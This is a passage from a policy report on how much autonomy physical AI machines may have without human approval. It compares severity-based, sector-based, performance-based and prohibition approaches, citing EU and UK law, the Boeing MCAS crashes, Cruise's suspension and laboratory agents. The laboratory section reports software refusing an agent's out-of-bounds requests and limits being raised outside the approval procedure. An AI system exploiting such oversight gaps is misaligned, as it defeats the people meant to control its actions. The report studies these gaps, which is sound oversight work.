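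SCSP's framework includes something like consent. Regulators who use it score a "lack of optionality", meaning that people have little choice about whether the technology affects them. But the framework counts this as one of four factors in the *likelihood* of harm, along with probability, frequency and the difficulty of detecting a fault. That seems the wrong place for it. People who can't opt out may well be hurt more often, but imposing a danger on them would still be objectionable if the probability of harm were the same.

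These relations vary within a sector, which weakens the argument from consent. A hospital contains patients who signed a consent form, patients who arrived unconscious, visitors, and cleaners. The officer whom the Phalanx killed in 1989 had accepted the dangers of naval service, but a passenger on a passing ferry would not have. If limits should depend on consent, there should be one threshold for willing patients, another for trained staff and another for bystanders in every sector. The sector would then be only a rough guide to who is likely to be nearby.

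A defender can reply that sectors create these relations. Hospitals have consent forms and rules for patients who can't sign them, laboratories keep training records, and armed forces have rules about whom they may endanger. Without such institutions, a robot's owner would have no reliable way to tell a volunteer from a bystander. This is a reason to set limits by sector, though not to defer to a sector that ignores the distinction.

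### Two philosophical versions

Michael Walzer's *Spheres of Justice* (1983) is the best-known philosophical argument that fairness has different rules in different parts of life. Walzer holds that each kind of social good should be distributed on its own grounds, which depend on what the good means to the people who share it. Medical care should go to the sick, public office to the qualified, and most commodities to whoever will pay for them. Walzer can accept that some people will do better than others within each sphere, but he objects to "dominance", in which success in one sphere brings advantages in another, as when a rich man buys a seat in the legislature.

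Permission to act alone resembles an office in this sense, because someone grants it for reasons that may be right or wrong. If a robot has moved ten million boxes without an accident, that record is a good reason to let it keep moving boxes, but it does little to qualify the robot for work on a hospital ward. The manufacturer's market share doesn't qualify it either. Walzer's idea therefore supports tying permission to a machine's operating conditions, and it explains why a company shouldn't be able to buy an exemption.

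Walzer's theory supports sector-based limits less well in other respects. He is mainly concerned with goods that members of a political community distribute among themselves, whereas a machine's errors can harm outsiders. A civilian near a navy's target, for example, has no part in the navy's understanding of acceptable danger. Ronald Dworkin, reviewing Walzer's book in 1983, also objected that people often disagree about what a good means, and that an appeal to shared meanings can't settle such a dispute. This objection is especially relevant to new machines, because surgeons, patients and engineers may not yet share a view about whether a robot may close a wound by itself.

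Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy is more helpful with new technology. In *Privacy in Context* (2010), she argues that a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of its context, which she calls "contextual integrity". She describes a flow by its sender, its recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes. A patient may tell her doctor about a heart condition in confidence. If the doctor then tells the patient's employer, the information is the same but the flow breaks the norms of medicine.

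One can describe a machine's act in a similar way, by asking what acts, on whom, under whose oversight, how, and on what terms. An implanted defibrillator shocks a patient, using settings chosen by a cardiologist, on the condition that the patient agreed to the implant. Suppose a prison fitted inmates with a device that gave an equally strong shock whenever they tried to leave. The severity might be identical, but the medical permission would not apply to the prison's device.

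Nissenbaum's procedure for judging new practices gives established norms the benefit of the doubt, but a new practice may replace them if it better serves the values and purposes of the context. If nurses have always confirmed doses, a hospital that wants to let a pump skip that step should show that patients do at least as well. Lower staff costs wouldn't be enough on their own. Sector norms are therefore less conservative than they first appear, because they can change to allow machines more autonomy.

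The analogy with privacy fails for physical harm. In Nissenbaum's account, a flow of information violates privacy because it breaks the norms of its context, but a death is bad whether or not anyone broke a norm. If a pump kills a patient while the hospital is following every custom of the profession, the customs may be at fault. Context can help decide who may expose whom to a danger, and on what terms, but it doesn't reduce the harm. So even someone who favors limits set by sector norms needs some measure of severity.

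### Governments that rely on sector regulators

Britain has relied on sector regulators for AI since a white paper of March 2023, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. The government gave existing regulators five principles on safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and redress, and left each regulator to apply them in its own field. It proposed no new AI regulator and no immediate legislation. According to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, the government wanted to be flexible and agile and to encourage innovation. In the white paper, it also declined to assign a level of risk to a whole sector because, for example, software that looks for superficial scratches on machinery can be low-risk even in critical infrastructure.

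The policy has survived a change of governing party and three prime ministers. In November 2025 a minister, Baroness Lloyd, told Parliament that "we regulate on a context-specific approach" (quoted in Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK*). But in 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament, called the law on AI "patchy and confused" and complained that no single body coordinates it. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), asked for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. Its press notice, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed*, added that regulators can't test AI systems before release or stop the release of dangerous ones. That is less true of physical machines, since many medical devices and all airliners need an outside body's approval before anyone may sell or fly them.

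In its reply on 20 November 2026, the government stressed that specialist regulators would continue to have a role, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* notes that the government did not commit to an AI Bill or a statutory oversight body, though it will keep the framework under review. Ten days later Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that agreement on international principles should come before further national law.

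Ministers do want more central power over the companies that build AI. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that a clause they proposed in October for a cybersecurity bill would give them broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham also called for a principle that applies everywhere, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He was concerned about advanced models that might improve themselves without human direction. If the principle applied to each act of every machine, it would forbid the implanted defibrillator.

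India is moving in a similar direction. Officials there would rather use existing laws than create a separate regime for AI, according to NDTV's *AI Liability Framework, Safety Institute*, although a lawyer it quotes, N. S. Nappinai, thinks the country needs a robust AI law soon. Meanwhile, regulators have begun to address AI in their own sectors. Mint's *AI governance* lists work by the central bank and the securities and insurance regulators, and guidelines from the telecoms regulator that propose human oversight and incident reporting.

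Britain, India and SCSP favour sector regulators, but this does not amount to a policy that each sector should choose its own autonomy threshold for physical machines. A sector regulator may still reason from severity. SCSP gives every regulator the same template, with four measures of severity: how acute the harm is, how widely it spreads, whether it falls disproportionately on some group, and how long it lasts. Each regulator then chooses its own weights and cut-offs, because SCSP thinks sectors have different risk thresholds. Regulators can use the template to identify uses that deserve their attention, but it does not specify what they should do about them.

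### Rules written for people

Many sector norms were designed around human workers, and some of them make little sense for a machine. A driving examiner who watches a learner for forty minutes can infer much about the driving she didn't see, because a person who can handle one junction can usually handle the next. The same inference is much weaker for a robot, which could pass the written part of a nursing exam and then drop a patient. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are founding a research laboratory for robot safety, report that models that recognise a danger in the abstract have still acted unsafely when they met it in a concrete situation.

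Human errors are also more independent of one another than robot errors. A careless nurse endangers the patients on her ward, while a bad software update can put the same fault into every robot of one model overnight. The threat of losing a licence makes a nurse careful, but it can influence a robot only through the people who build and run it.

Older rules for machinery have problems too. Britain's 1998 regulations on work equipment generally require that a machine start only when someone deliberately operates a control, except when an automatic device restarts as part of its normal operating cycle. That exception is clear enough for a bottling machine, but it's hard to say what the normal cycle is for a robot that chooses its next task from what it sees, and so hard to say when a person has to operate the control.

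Outdated norms can be too strict or too lenient. According to Alt and colleagues, robot safety standards aim mainly to prevent collisions with dangerous force, so most tasks that involve contact currently need a fence or similar equipment. This rules out much useful work beside people. But the standards don't cover a robot that hands a knife to a toddler, because there is no collision. Perlo and colleagues also find that even recent updates don't address highly autonomous robots that can reason.

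Sectors can write new norms, and sometimes do. In aviation, for example, EU drone regulators kept the old idea of a responsible pilot but changed what the pilot has to know. Their rules distinguish an automatic drone, which flies a route someone planned in advance, from an autonomous one, which can change course without a pilot intervening. According to Perlo and colleagues, every drone must still have a remote pilot who takes responsibility for the flight, and pilots of autonomous drones must pass tests of theory and practical skill.

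If the only question were whether norms can change, I would say the issue is how quickly they do. Aviation had decades of experience with autopilots before drones arrived, while care homes have no comparable experience.

 Until a sector has written rules that fit the machine, its norms are a weak basis for letting the machine act alone.

### Limits that suit the sector

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is the usual outcome, because an industry cares far more about its own rules than anyone else does. Robot makers have the same motives as other industries. Perlo and colleagues expect companies to resist government oversight, at the expense of safety, because they can make money by selling robots quickly.

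The Boeing 737 MAX shows how this can distort a decision about autonomy. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets selected employees of a manufacturer do much of the work of certifying its aircraft. Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilots' approval, based on a single sensor at a time. The pilots were supposed to notice and correct any mistakes the software made. In this report's terms, Boeing had allowed the machine to act under human supervision. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

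Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. In 2020, a US House committee reported that, years earlier, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no sign that they had told the agency.

A severity-based limit might not have prevented the crashes, because aviation already grades failures by severity. Boeing had rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", partly because it expected the pilots to cope. A company that can grade its own machine can distort either kind of limit. In aviation's defense, the sector did eventually correct itself, though only after the second crash and partly through Congress, which is outside the sector. Regulators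 grounded the aircraft, and Congress tightened the FAA's control over the company employees who act on its behalf.

Self-certification is still common where the stakes seem lower. Perlo and colleagues point out that national aviation authorities in the EU often accept drone pilots' own declarations that their flights pose little threat to people nearby. This is cheap and may be sensible for a small drone over an empty field, but it becomes harder to defend as the drone gets heavier and more people are nearby.

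Governments can also push regulators towards permissiveness. CMS's *UK AI Opportunities Action Plan 2026 progress report* says British regulators must report each year on how they have enabled AI-driven innovation and growth in their sectors. This duty isn't regulatory capture, and growth may include safer machines. Still, it gives regulators a regular reason to raise an autonomy threshold, while the main reason to lower one arises only after an accident.

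The danger of self-serving limits depends a good deal on who gets hurt. Airlines lose passengers after a crash, and a hospital's patients can sue or go elsewhere. People who live downwind of a laboratory have less influence over it, and foreign civilians have almost none over a navy. Sector norms deserve more trust, and outside checks matter less, when the people at risk have some power within the sector.

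### One robot in three workplaces

General-purpose robots raise a different problem because they don't belong to any one sector. For example, a British company might rent out a two-armed wheeled robot by the day. The robot could stack boxes in a warehouse on Monday, mix reagents in a university laboratory on Wednesday, and carry linen and help a nurse lift a patient in a hospital on Friday.

Some rules would apply all week. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect their staff, and others affected by their work, so far as is reasonably practicable. The 1998 regulations on work equipment require that the robot be suitable for its task, that it be maintained, and that its users be trained. Other rules would depend on where the robot was working.

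| Day | Main additional rules | What they control |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, warehouse | ISO 10218, a voluntary standard for industrial robots | Risk assessment, protective measures, stopping functions |
| Wednesday, laboratory | Control of Substances Hazardous to Health Regulations 2002; the university's own safety procedures | People's exposure to dangerous substances |
| Friday, hospital | Lifting Operations and Lifting Equipment Regulations 1998; medical device law, if the maker intends a medical purpose; nurses' professional duties | Regular examination of equipment that lifts people; evidence of safety before sale; the patient's care and consent |

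On all three days the law covers injury in detail but includes very little about how much the robot may decide for itself. The warehouse could put the robot behind a fence and let it choose which box to move next. The laboratory might let it work overnight from a list that a chemist had approved. Neither arrangement would work in the hospital, because the robot has to touch a patient to lift them, and the nurse would probably have to approve each lift. So the same machine could reasonably have three autonomy thresholds in a week, as the sector view predicts.

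Sector norms leave gaps mostly between workplaces. Suppose a warehouse, a laboratory and a hospital rent the same robot in one week, and its grip sometimes loosens without warning. On Monday it drops a box, and the warehouse sweeps up. On Wednesday it drops a flask, and the laboratory records this in its own log. The hospital may not hear about either incident before the robot drops a patient on Friday. Each sector handled its own incident sensibly, but nobody saw the pattern. The rental company might have seen it if it collected the logs and had a reason to look. A rule requiring rental companies to report faults to every customer would close this gap, but no single sector could impose it.

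The manufacturer can also influence which rules apply. British law classifies a product as a medical device largely by its maker's intended purpose. A company that sells the robot for lifting patients must meet the requirements for medical devices, but one that calls it a general-purpose assistant may avoid them, even if it can guess that hospitals will use it to lift patients. The hospital would then carry more responsibility for a use that the manufacturer never had to test.

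Defenders of sector limits can point out that people already work across sectors. An electrician may work in a warehouse, a laboratory and a hospital in one week. She has one qualification, but follows each site's rules and asks for its permits. A robot could similarly have one certificate and a separate permission for each place. Perlo and colleagues propose a mandatory certificate much like this, with a document stating how a robot was trained, how it performed in safety tests and which domains it was designed for. Governments could then confine the robot to those domains, as EU machinery law already does in part.

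An electrician who walks into a hospital knows that different rules apply there, but someone has to change the robot's settings. If the rental company forgets on Thursday night, the robot arrives on the ward with a chemist's permission to work unattended. It would therefore be sensible to program the robot not to move at a new site until a named person there has loaded that site's limits.

Standards for the machine itself are also unfinished. Perlo and colleagues note that the International Organization for Standardization announced plans in May 2025 for a standard on humanoid robots. Such robots need one partly because cutting the power makes a fixed arm safer but may make a robot that balances on two legs fall on the person who pressed the button. That hazard is much the same in a warehouse and on a hospital ward, so it makes little sense for each sector to discover it separately.

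Some places where robots could work don't belong to any sector. Perlo and colleagues observe that self-driving cars could build on a century of motoring law, whereas robots for home care or education have no such foundation, and it is unclear which US regulator would oversee many of them. If the company rented its robot to a family on Saturday, product safety and liability law would still apply, but there would be no professional body, ethics committee or safety officer. Whoever had the app would decide how much the robot may do alone.

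## Views that combine the two measures or reject both

The most obvious way to combine severity with sector norms is to set a common legal minimum, to which hospitals and laboratories could add stricter rules. The European Union has built something like this. A minimum would help in the case of the family that rents a robot on Saturday, because the robot would have to meet it even in their kitchen. Other people would set the limit by neither measure. Some would let a machine do alone whatever it has shown it can do well, while others would forbid machines to make certain decisions, however good their record.

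### A minimum that sectors may tighten

The possible human roles, from strictest to most permissive, are approval, supervision and none. Under a common minimum, a machine's autonomy threshold is the stricter of two limits, one that applies to every machine that could cause equally severe harm and one that the sector chooses. For example, the common limit might require supervision of any machine that could kill one person.

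| Machine | Common rule | Sector's own limit | Combined limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reagent robot working overnight | Supervision | No human role | Supervision |
| Robot closing a surgical wound | Supervision | Approval | Approval |
| Implanted defibrillator | Supervision | No human role | Supervision |

The combined limit is stricter than a purely severity-based one only for the surgical robot, because the hospital's rule is stricter. It is stricter than a purely sector-based one for the reagent robot and the implanted defibrillator, because their sectors are more lenient. This may be an improvement for the reagent robot, since somebody would have to watch it. But nobody can supervise a defibrillator inside a patient who has just collapsed, and cardiologists couldn't grant an exception, because sectors may only tighten the rule.

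The legislature would have to write the exception itself or lower the minimum until it hardly limited the other machines. It could instead make the minimum a set of duties for the maker, such as testing the machine and designing it for oversight, without specifying the exact human role. The EU chose this last option.

### How a machine becomes high-risk in EU law

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act bans a few uses of AI, imposes detailed duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems, and imposes much lighter duties on everyone else. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity (AGORA's *EU AI Act*, 2024, an archive copy of the law as adopted), so the minimum doesn't depend on severity alone.

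A physical machine usually becomes high-risk through product law. The AI must be a product that certain EU laws cover, or a safety component of one, and those laws must require an outside body to assess the product before sale. These laws cover medical devices, lifts, toys and many other products. Software that controls how deep a surgical robot cuts would normally meet both conditions.

This route relies on judgements the sectors had already made. If a product law lets every maker certify its own goods, the AI inside them isn't high-risk by this route, even if it could kill someone. A July 2026 amendment also excludes AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or automation, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A program that only shortens a robot arm's path would still count if a fault could swing the arm into a worker.

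The other route is a list of uses in eight areas, which the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas gives as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Most of these uses threaten people's rights more than their physical safety, but the list would include an AI system that controls safety valves in a gas network. A listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task.

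The European Commission can add a use to the list if the use falls within one of the eight areas and is at least as risky as those already listed. It has to consider how intense the harm could be, how many people it could affect, how reversible it is, how autonomously the system acts, whether a person can override the system, and whether people can opt out. Harm to health or safety never counts as easily reversible. So the Commission chooses additions partly by severity, but only in areas that the legislators selected.

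The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would not exempt a system from high-risk classification because an employee reviews its outputs, according to Cuatrecasas, since classification depends on the system's intended purpose. Human oversight is one of the requirements that apply once a system is classified as high-risk.

### What Article 14 requires

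Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Severity counts as part of the risks, and the sector counts mainly as part of the context. The maker can build the oversight measures into the machine or specify measures for the user to carry out. Where appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, override its output, and stop it in a safe state.

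None of this requires human approval in general. The Act comes closest with remote biometric identification, where two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. One maker of infusion pumps might have the pump wait for a nurse to approve each change of dose, while another fits an alarm and a stop button, and either design might comply. The Act requires both companies to justify the threshold they chose, but medical norms would have to settle most of the remaining choice between the two designs.

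The flexible wording also avoids the problem with the defibrillator. A conventional defibrillator that follows fixed rules may not count as AI under the Act, since the definition covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs. One that has learned to classify heart rhythms probably would count. Its maker could argue that a stop button for the patient would be neither appropriate nor proportionate, and that the cardiologist's settings and regular check-ups are the right kind of oversight.

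### New dates and a separate path for machinery

Most of this has yet to take effect. The high-risk rules were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026 and to products a year later, but the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the dates to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

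Models first sold before August 2028 may stay on sale without meeting the Act's high-risk rules, as long as their design doesn't change significantly. A hospital could therefore buy a new surgical robot of an exempt model in 2032, though the law on medical devices would still apply to it.

Medical devices must still meet the AI duties on top of the existing device rules, as *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026) explains. To reduce duplication, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where some AI duties can be dropped because a product law already protects people at least as well. In principle, a common minimum should work this way, with a sector substituting its own rule only if that rule is as protective.

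For machinery, including most industrial robots, the amendment leaves more to sector law. Very little of the AI Act now applies to machinery directly. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements, including human oversight, to the EU's Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) described the reform before its adoption as a clear shift towards sector-specific product safety law. The minimum requirements should stay roughly the same, but machinery specialists will apply them. If the Commission misses its deadline, factory robots will lack AI rules that already cover robots in operating theatres.

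The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive of 2006. It already limits the autonomy of machines whose behaviour can evolve through learning. Their control systems must keep them within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. A warehouse robot could learn to stack boxes better, for example, but not to unload lorries in the yard. An outside body must also assess safety components that learn in this way.

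### Armies and laboratories

The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. In the Council of the EU's text, the recitals, which give the reasons for each provision, describe public international law as the more appropriate framework for lethal force and note that national security is the sole responsibility of each member state.

The exclusion depends on what a machine is used for. A tracked robot is outside the Act when an army uses it to search buildings for explosives. The Act applies if the army lends the robot to the police, although it could injure a bystander just as badly in either case.

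The exclusion for science is narrower, covering AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It would apply to a robot that a university builds to run its own chemistry experiments, but not to a commercial robot that drug factories also buy, because under the recitals any other AI system remains subject to the Act even when researchers use it. Researchers who fall outside the Act must still follow recognised ethical and professional standards, which are sector norms.

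People who favour severity-based limits will find these exclusions hard to accept. Weapons are meant to do severe harm, and they are the only machines the Act leaves entirely to other rules. The legislators had a reason, since armed forces already have a body of law about killing, and it's doubtful that product inspectors would apply it better. But if the common minimum is supposed to protect people from sectors that are too lenient, foreign civilians need that protection more than most people do.

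### Autonomy that depends on performance

Hospitals let a junior surgeon do more alone as her record grows, and a machine's autonomy could grow in the same way. The limit would depend on how well the machine has performed under stated operating conditions, loosening as good evidence accumulated and tightening after failures. The US Defense Science Board's 2016 definition fits this approach, treating autonomy as a decision delegated to an authorised entity within specific boundaries. Casanovas and Noriega (2026) quote it approvingly in *Governance of Artificial Agency and AI Value Chains*.

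Aviation has limited machines other than AI this way for decades. American rules once kept twin-engined airliners within 60 minutes of an airport, in case an engine failed. In 1985 the FAA began to allow 120 minutes for engines that shut down in flight no more than about five times in 100,000 hours. In 1988 it allowed 180 minutes if the rate was no more than about two, usually after the airline had flown for a year at the 120-minute limit. The evidence about the engines changed over this period, while the sector and the worst credible accident stayed the same.

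Showing that a lethal error is rare takes a lot of evidence. If a machine makes one with probability *p* in each act, the probability of *n* acts without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*, an engineer needs enough acts without an error to bring that probability down to 5%, or about 3/*p* acts. In the earlier example of a two-dollar check and a death valued at 10 million dollars, approval was worth its cost if it prevented more than two deaths in ten million acts. A machine would need about 15 million acts without a death to show that it was safe enough to act without approval.

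A laboratory robot that performs 1,000 steps a day would take 41 years to complete about 15 million steps. A hundred identical robots would take five months, but their steps could be counted together only if they ran the same software in similar conditions. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND Corporation's *Driving to Safety*, made this kind of calculation for self-driving cars. The cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe as American drivers, and a test fleet of 100 cars would take more than 12 years to drive that far.

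Severity therefore affects even a limit based on performance. If a harm is a hundred times as bad, the error rate must be a hundred times lower, and demonstrating that rate takes a hundred times as many actions without an error. For work with a pathogen that could spread worldwide, nobody could collect enough experience, and a single failure during the trial might cause the catastrophe. Engineers can partly make up for this by counting near misses, testing components separately and running simulations, but the reality gap makes simulation weaker evidence for robots that learn.

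Changes to the software raise a similar problem. If an update alters how the robot makes decisions, some of its record comes from software it no longer runs. A strict regulator would restart the count after each update, which might discourage the company from fixing known faults, while a lenient one might credit 15 million clean acts to a program that had performed none of them. The AI Act takes a middle position by treating an unplanned change as substantial if it affects compliance or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. It also requires makers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds chosen beforehand, so it includes a small part of the performance view.

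California's driverless taxis show how quickly regulators can loosen or tighten a limit. In August 2023 a state regulator allowed the company Cruise to offer paid rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. In October one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. Three weeks later, the state's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it concluded that the company had misrepresented safety information. The regulators had relied on evidence from the company seeking permission, a weakness of most performance-based schemes.

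A performance-based limit would give an infusion pump with a long clean record more autonomy than a new one, whereas a severity-based limit would treat them the same because either could kill a patient. It could also let the proven pump adjust doses alone where a sector-based limit would require nurses to confirm them, as they always had. In a sector with permissive norms, a performance-based limit would be stricter than a sector-based one. A laboratory used to running equipment unattended overnight would have to watch a new robot until the robot had a record of its own.

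### Tracking authority, autonomy and accountability

A machine's role can change without anyone deciding to change it. If doctors come to trust a hospital's treatment recommendation program so much that they almost never overrule it, the program is in practice making the decisions, even though its official role is still to advise. Fixed tiers of risk or autonomy can miss such shifts, so Engin and Hand (2025), in *Toward Adaptive Categories*, propose "dimensional governance" to detect them.

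They would track a system along three dimensions: decision authority (who really makes the decisions), process autonomy (how far the system runs without human intervention) and accountability (how responsibility for the results is spread among the people and organisations involved). Their example is an AI system that dispatches emergency services. At first, human dispatchers make the decisions and are clearly accountable for them. As the city relies on the system more, it increasingly acts in real time, and responsibility spreads among dispatchers, developers and city managers. Emergency dispatch is on the EU's list of high-risk uses, so the system's legal category could stay the same throughout.

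Engin and Hand identify several points at which oversight should change. When people can no longer check every output, they should audit samples and have better procedures for exceptions. When a system moves from advising to deciding, it needs stronger ways to override it and a formal record of who is responsible for what. Oversight should also change when people can't follow how the system works and must judge it by its results, and when many systems begin to act collectively.

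This proposal would keep fixed tiers. The EU's categories could set the baseline, with closer tracking inside each one. Engin and Hand also warn against changing thresholds so often that nobody knows the rules. They do not argue that a good record should earn a machine more autonomy, so their proposal is more a way to notice that a threshold has been crossed than a way to choose one.

The proposal depends on measurement, which its proponents acknowledge is an unsolved problem. They suggest, for example, tracking how often clinicians override a diagnostic system. If the rate falls from 10% to 1%, the system may have improved, or the clinicians may have stopped checking, and the two explanations call for opposite responses. A hospital could tell them apart by inserting known errors into a few test cases, but someone would have to run those tests for as long as the system was in use.

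If tracking shows that the clinicians have stopped looking, the hospital would have reason to tighten the limit. Neither main view would provide that reason by itself, because the worst credible harm hasn't changed and the profession may regard the clinicians' new habit as normal.

### Decisions forbidden to machines

Some critics of autonomous weapons would object to them however well they performed, because they think a machine should never decide to kill a person. Robert Sparrow's version of this objection, in *Killer Robots* (2007), is that a just war requires someone who can fairly answer for each death. He considers who that could be when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could err, and they can't predict everything a learning system will do. The commander sent the weapon but didn't choose the target, and blaming the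 commander becomes less fair the more freely the weapon chooses. The machine can't suffer, so punishing it makes no sense. Sparrow concludes that it is wrong to use the weapon if none of them can fairly take the blame.

Peter Asaro (2012), in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems*, bases his argument on the rights to life and due process. A court needs a human judge because someone has to consider whether a rule fits the case. Asaro thinks killing in war similarly requires a person to judge, each time, that the killing is lawful and justified. States therefore have a duty not to hand the decision to a machine, even one that is good at distinguishing soldiers from civilians.

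Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made the argument from dignity in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. He held that machines lack morality and mortality and so shouldn't have the power of life and death over people. He thought a person should make that decision and feel the weight of each death. He asked states to suspend the development and use of autonomous weapons until they had agreed on international rules.

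The strongest reply is that a more accurate machine may spare lives. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin (2010) argues that robots could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, because a robot doesn't have to shoot first to protect itself and doesn't panic or want revenge. He cites a US Army survey in which about a tenth of soldiers and Marines in Iraq reported mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily.

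Suppose that human crews kill ten civilians by mistake in every 100 strikes, and a machine would kill five. Banning the machine would then mean five more deaths per 100 strikes, and the civilians at risk would presumably prefer the machine. Heyns anticipated this argument and asked whether it might be inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill even if they saved lives on average. Someone who answers yes has to explain to the five who would die under a ban why the dignity of others justifies their deaths. But the machine could also increase the total number of deaths. If it makes strikes so cheap that the army carries out 300 instead of 100, it will kill 15 civilians, even though each strike is safer.

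Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) answer Sparrow in *Just War and Robots' Killings*. Engineers build bridges to a stated tolerance for failure, and when a collapse falls within that tolerance, there may be nobody to blame. Simpson and Müller think the same can hold for a weapon, provided that governments regulate its reliability and that the risks fall fairly on the people exposed to them. This seems right about accidents, but it is less convincing when the weapon kills someone it selected as a target, because bridges don't select the people they kill. Governments could also name a responsible commander in advance, but Sparrow would object that blaming the commander could still be unfair.

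The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher (2016) doubts that a machine's decision to kill violates its victims' dignity more than other methods of killing do. A shell fired from 20 kilometres away kills people whom the gunner never sees, and few would say that the gunner's involvement gave them much dignity. Asaro could reply that someone at least judged the attack to be justified. But an officer who approves forty targets in ten minutes barely considers whether each attack is justified, so the dignity argument, if it works, also condemns much human practice in war.

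A ban of this kind would differ from both main views in what it allows. The defibrillator and an armed robot can each kill one person, so a severity-based limit treats them alike. The ban would allow the defibrillator, since nobody has delegated to it the decision that a patient should die. It would also allow the Phalanx to fire at missiles, even though a Phalanx killed an officer by mistake. A sector-based limit might let army robots but not police robots choose human targets, whereas the ban would stop both. If Asaro's comparison with courts is sound, a similar ban might also cover decisions that injure nobody, such as sending someone to prison for a week.

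European lawmakers have partly accepted this kind of reasoning. The recitals in the Council of the EU's text justify the AI Act's bans by appeal to human dignity and other fundamental values. One ban covers live facial recognition by police in public places. The Act also forbids anyone to take a decision with adverse legal effects on a person based solely on such a system's output. But the ban has exceptions for finding kidnapped people, preventing terrorist attacks and locating suspects in serious crimes, so the severity of the harm that police hope to prevent can override it. The Act doesn't apply to weapons, so its bans don't address the concerns of Sparrow, Asaro and Heyns.

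## Laboratory robots

A robot that handles reagents overnight from a chemist's list makes almost no decisions. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment, machines carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories* (Tobias and Wahab, 2025) describes an early example from 1988, a chemistry system that adjusted the timing and ingredients of a reaction to increase its yield.

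### Where a person can approve

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the basic cycle. Software starts from a representation of the laboratory's current knowledge, selects an experiment and translates it into instructions. Automated equipment carries them out, the software analyses the data, and the cycle repeats. Laboratories increasingly use language models for parts of this work, which requires the models to be more reliable, since a wrong command can damage equipment or endanger people.

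A person could approve only the goal and the range of conditions the software may try. A more cautious laboratory could have someone approve each experiment, or each set of instructions before any equipment moves. *PUDA* (2026) describes software that connects AI agents to laboratory hardware and allows an agent to draft a protocol, explain it and wait for consent before heating a reactor or applying a voltage. Other laboratories call on a person only when something goes wrong. *Integrating autonomy into automated research platforms* (Canty, Koscher and colleagues, 2023) describes a platform at MIT whose devices distinguish between errors they can recover from and errors that need human help.

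The MIT platform can also change its own plan, for example by adding a step to get around an obstacle. The researchers acknowledge that the finished procedure may differ substantially from the one its designer proposed. Tobias and Wahab, by contrast, think people should review and approve all experimental plans and code, and that the system should prevent any change afterwards. A chemist's approval means little if the robot can then rewrite the plan, but a robot that can't change anything will abandon experiments it could have rescued.

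Researchers can approve limits instead of a plan. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, tried this in Toronto with an AI agent and an instrument that separates mixtures and identifies what is in them. They wanted to know which of six oxidants produced the most of a particular dye. A researcher approved the objective, the method, the number of injections, the volume of each, and the samples the agent could use. The agent then chose what to measure and interpreted the results. It worked for up to 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 samples and analysing 16 results in that time.

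The software refused 12 of the agent's requests in the first 52 minutes, including one that came before the researcher had switched on its permission to act. But the limits could be changed outside the approval procedure. About 20 minutes after approving them, the researcher asked for every sample to be measured and raised the maximum number of injections from 20 to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new maximum went straight into the campaign's record. Ten more injections of a tiny sample are harmless, but the same gap would matter more if the limit were the temperature of a reactor.

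The researcher could stop the agent at any time, but a stop button provides supervision only while someone is watching. The agent's limited physical powers also matter. Each reaction had a volume of a fifth of a millilitre, and the software checked, for instance, that the instrument was free and that the method was on an approved list. It did not assess whether a mixture was chemically dangerous.

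### How autonomous laboratories are

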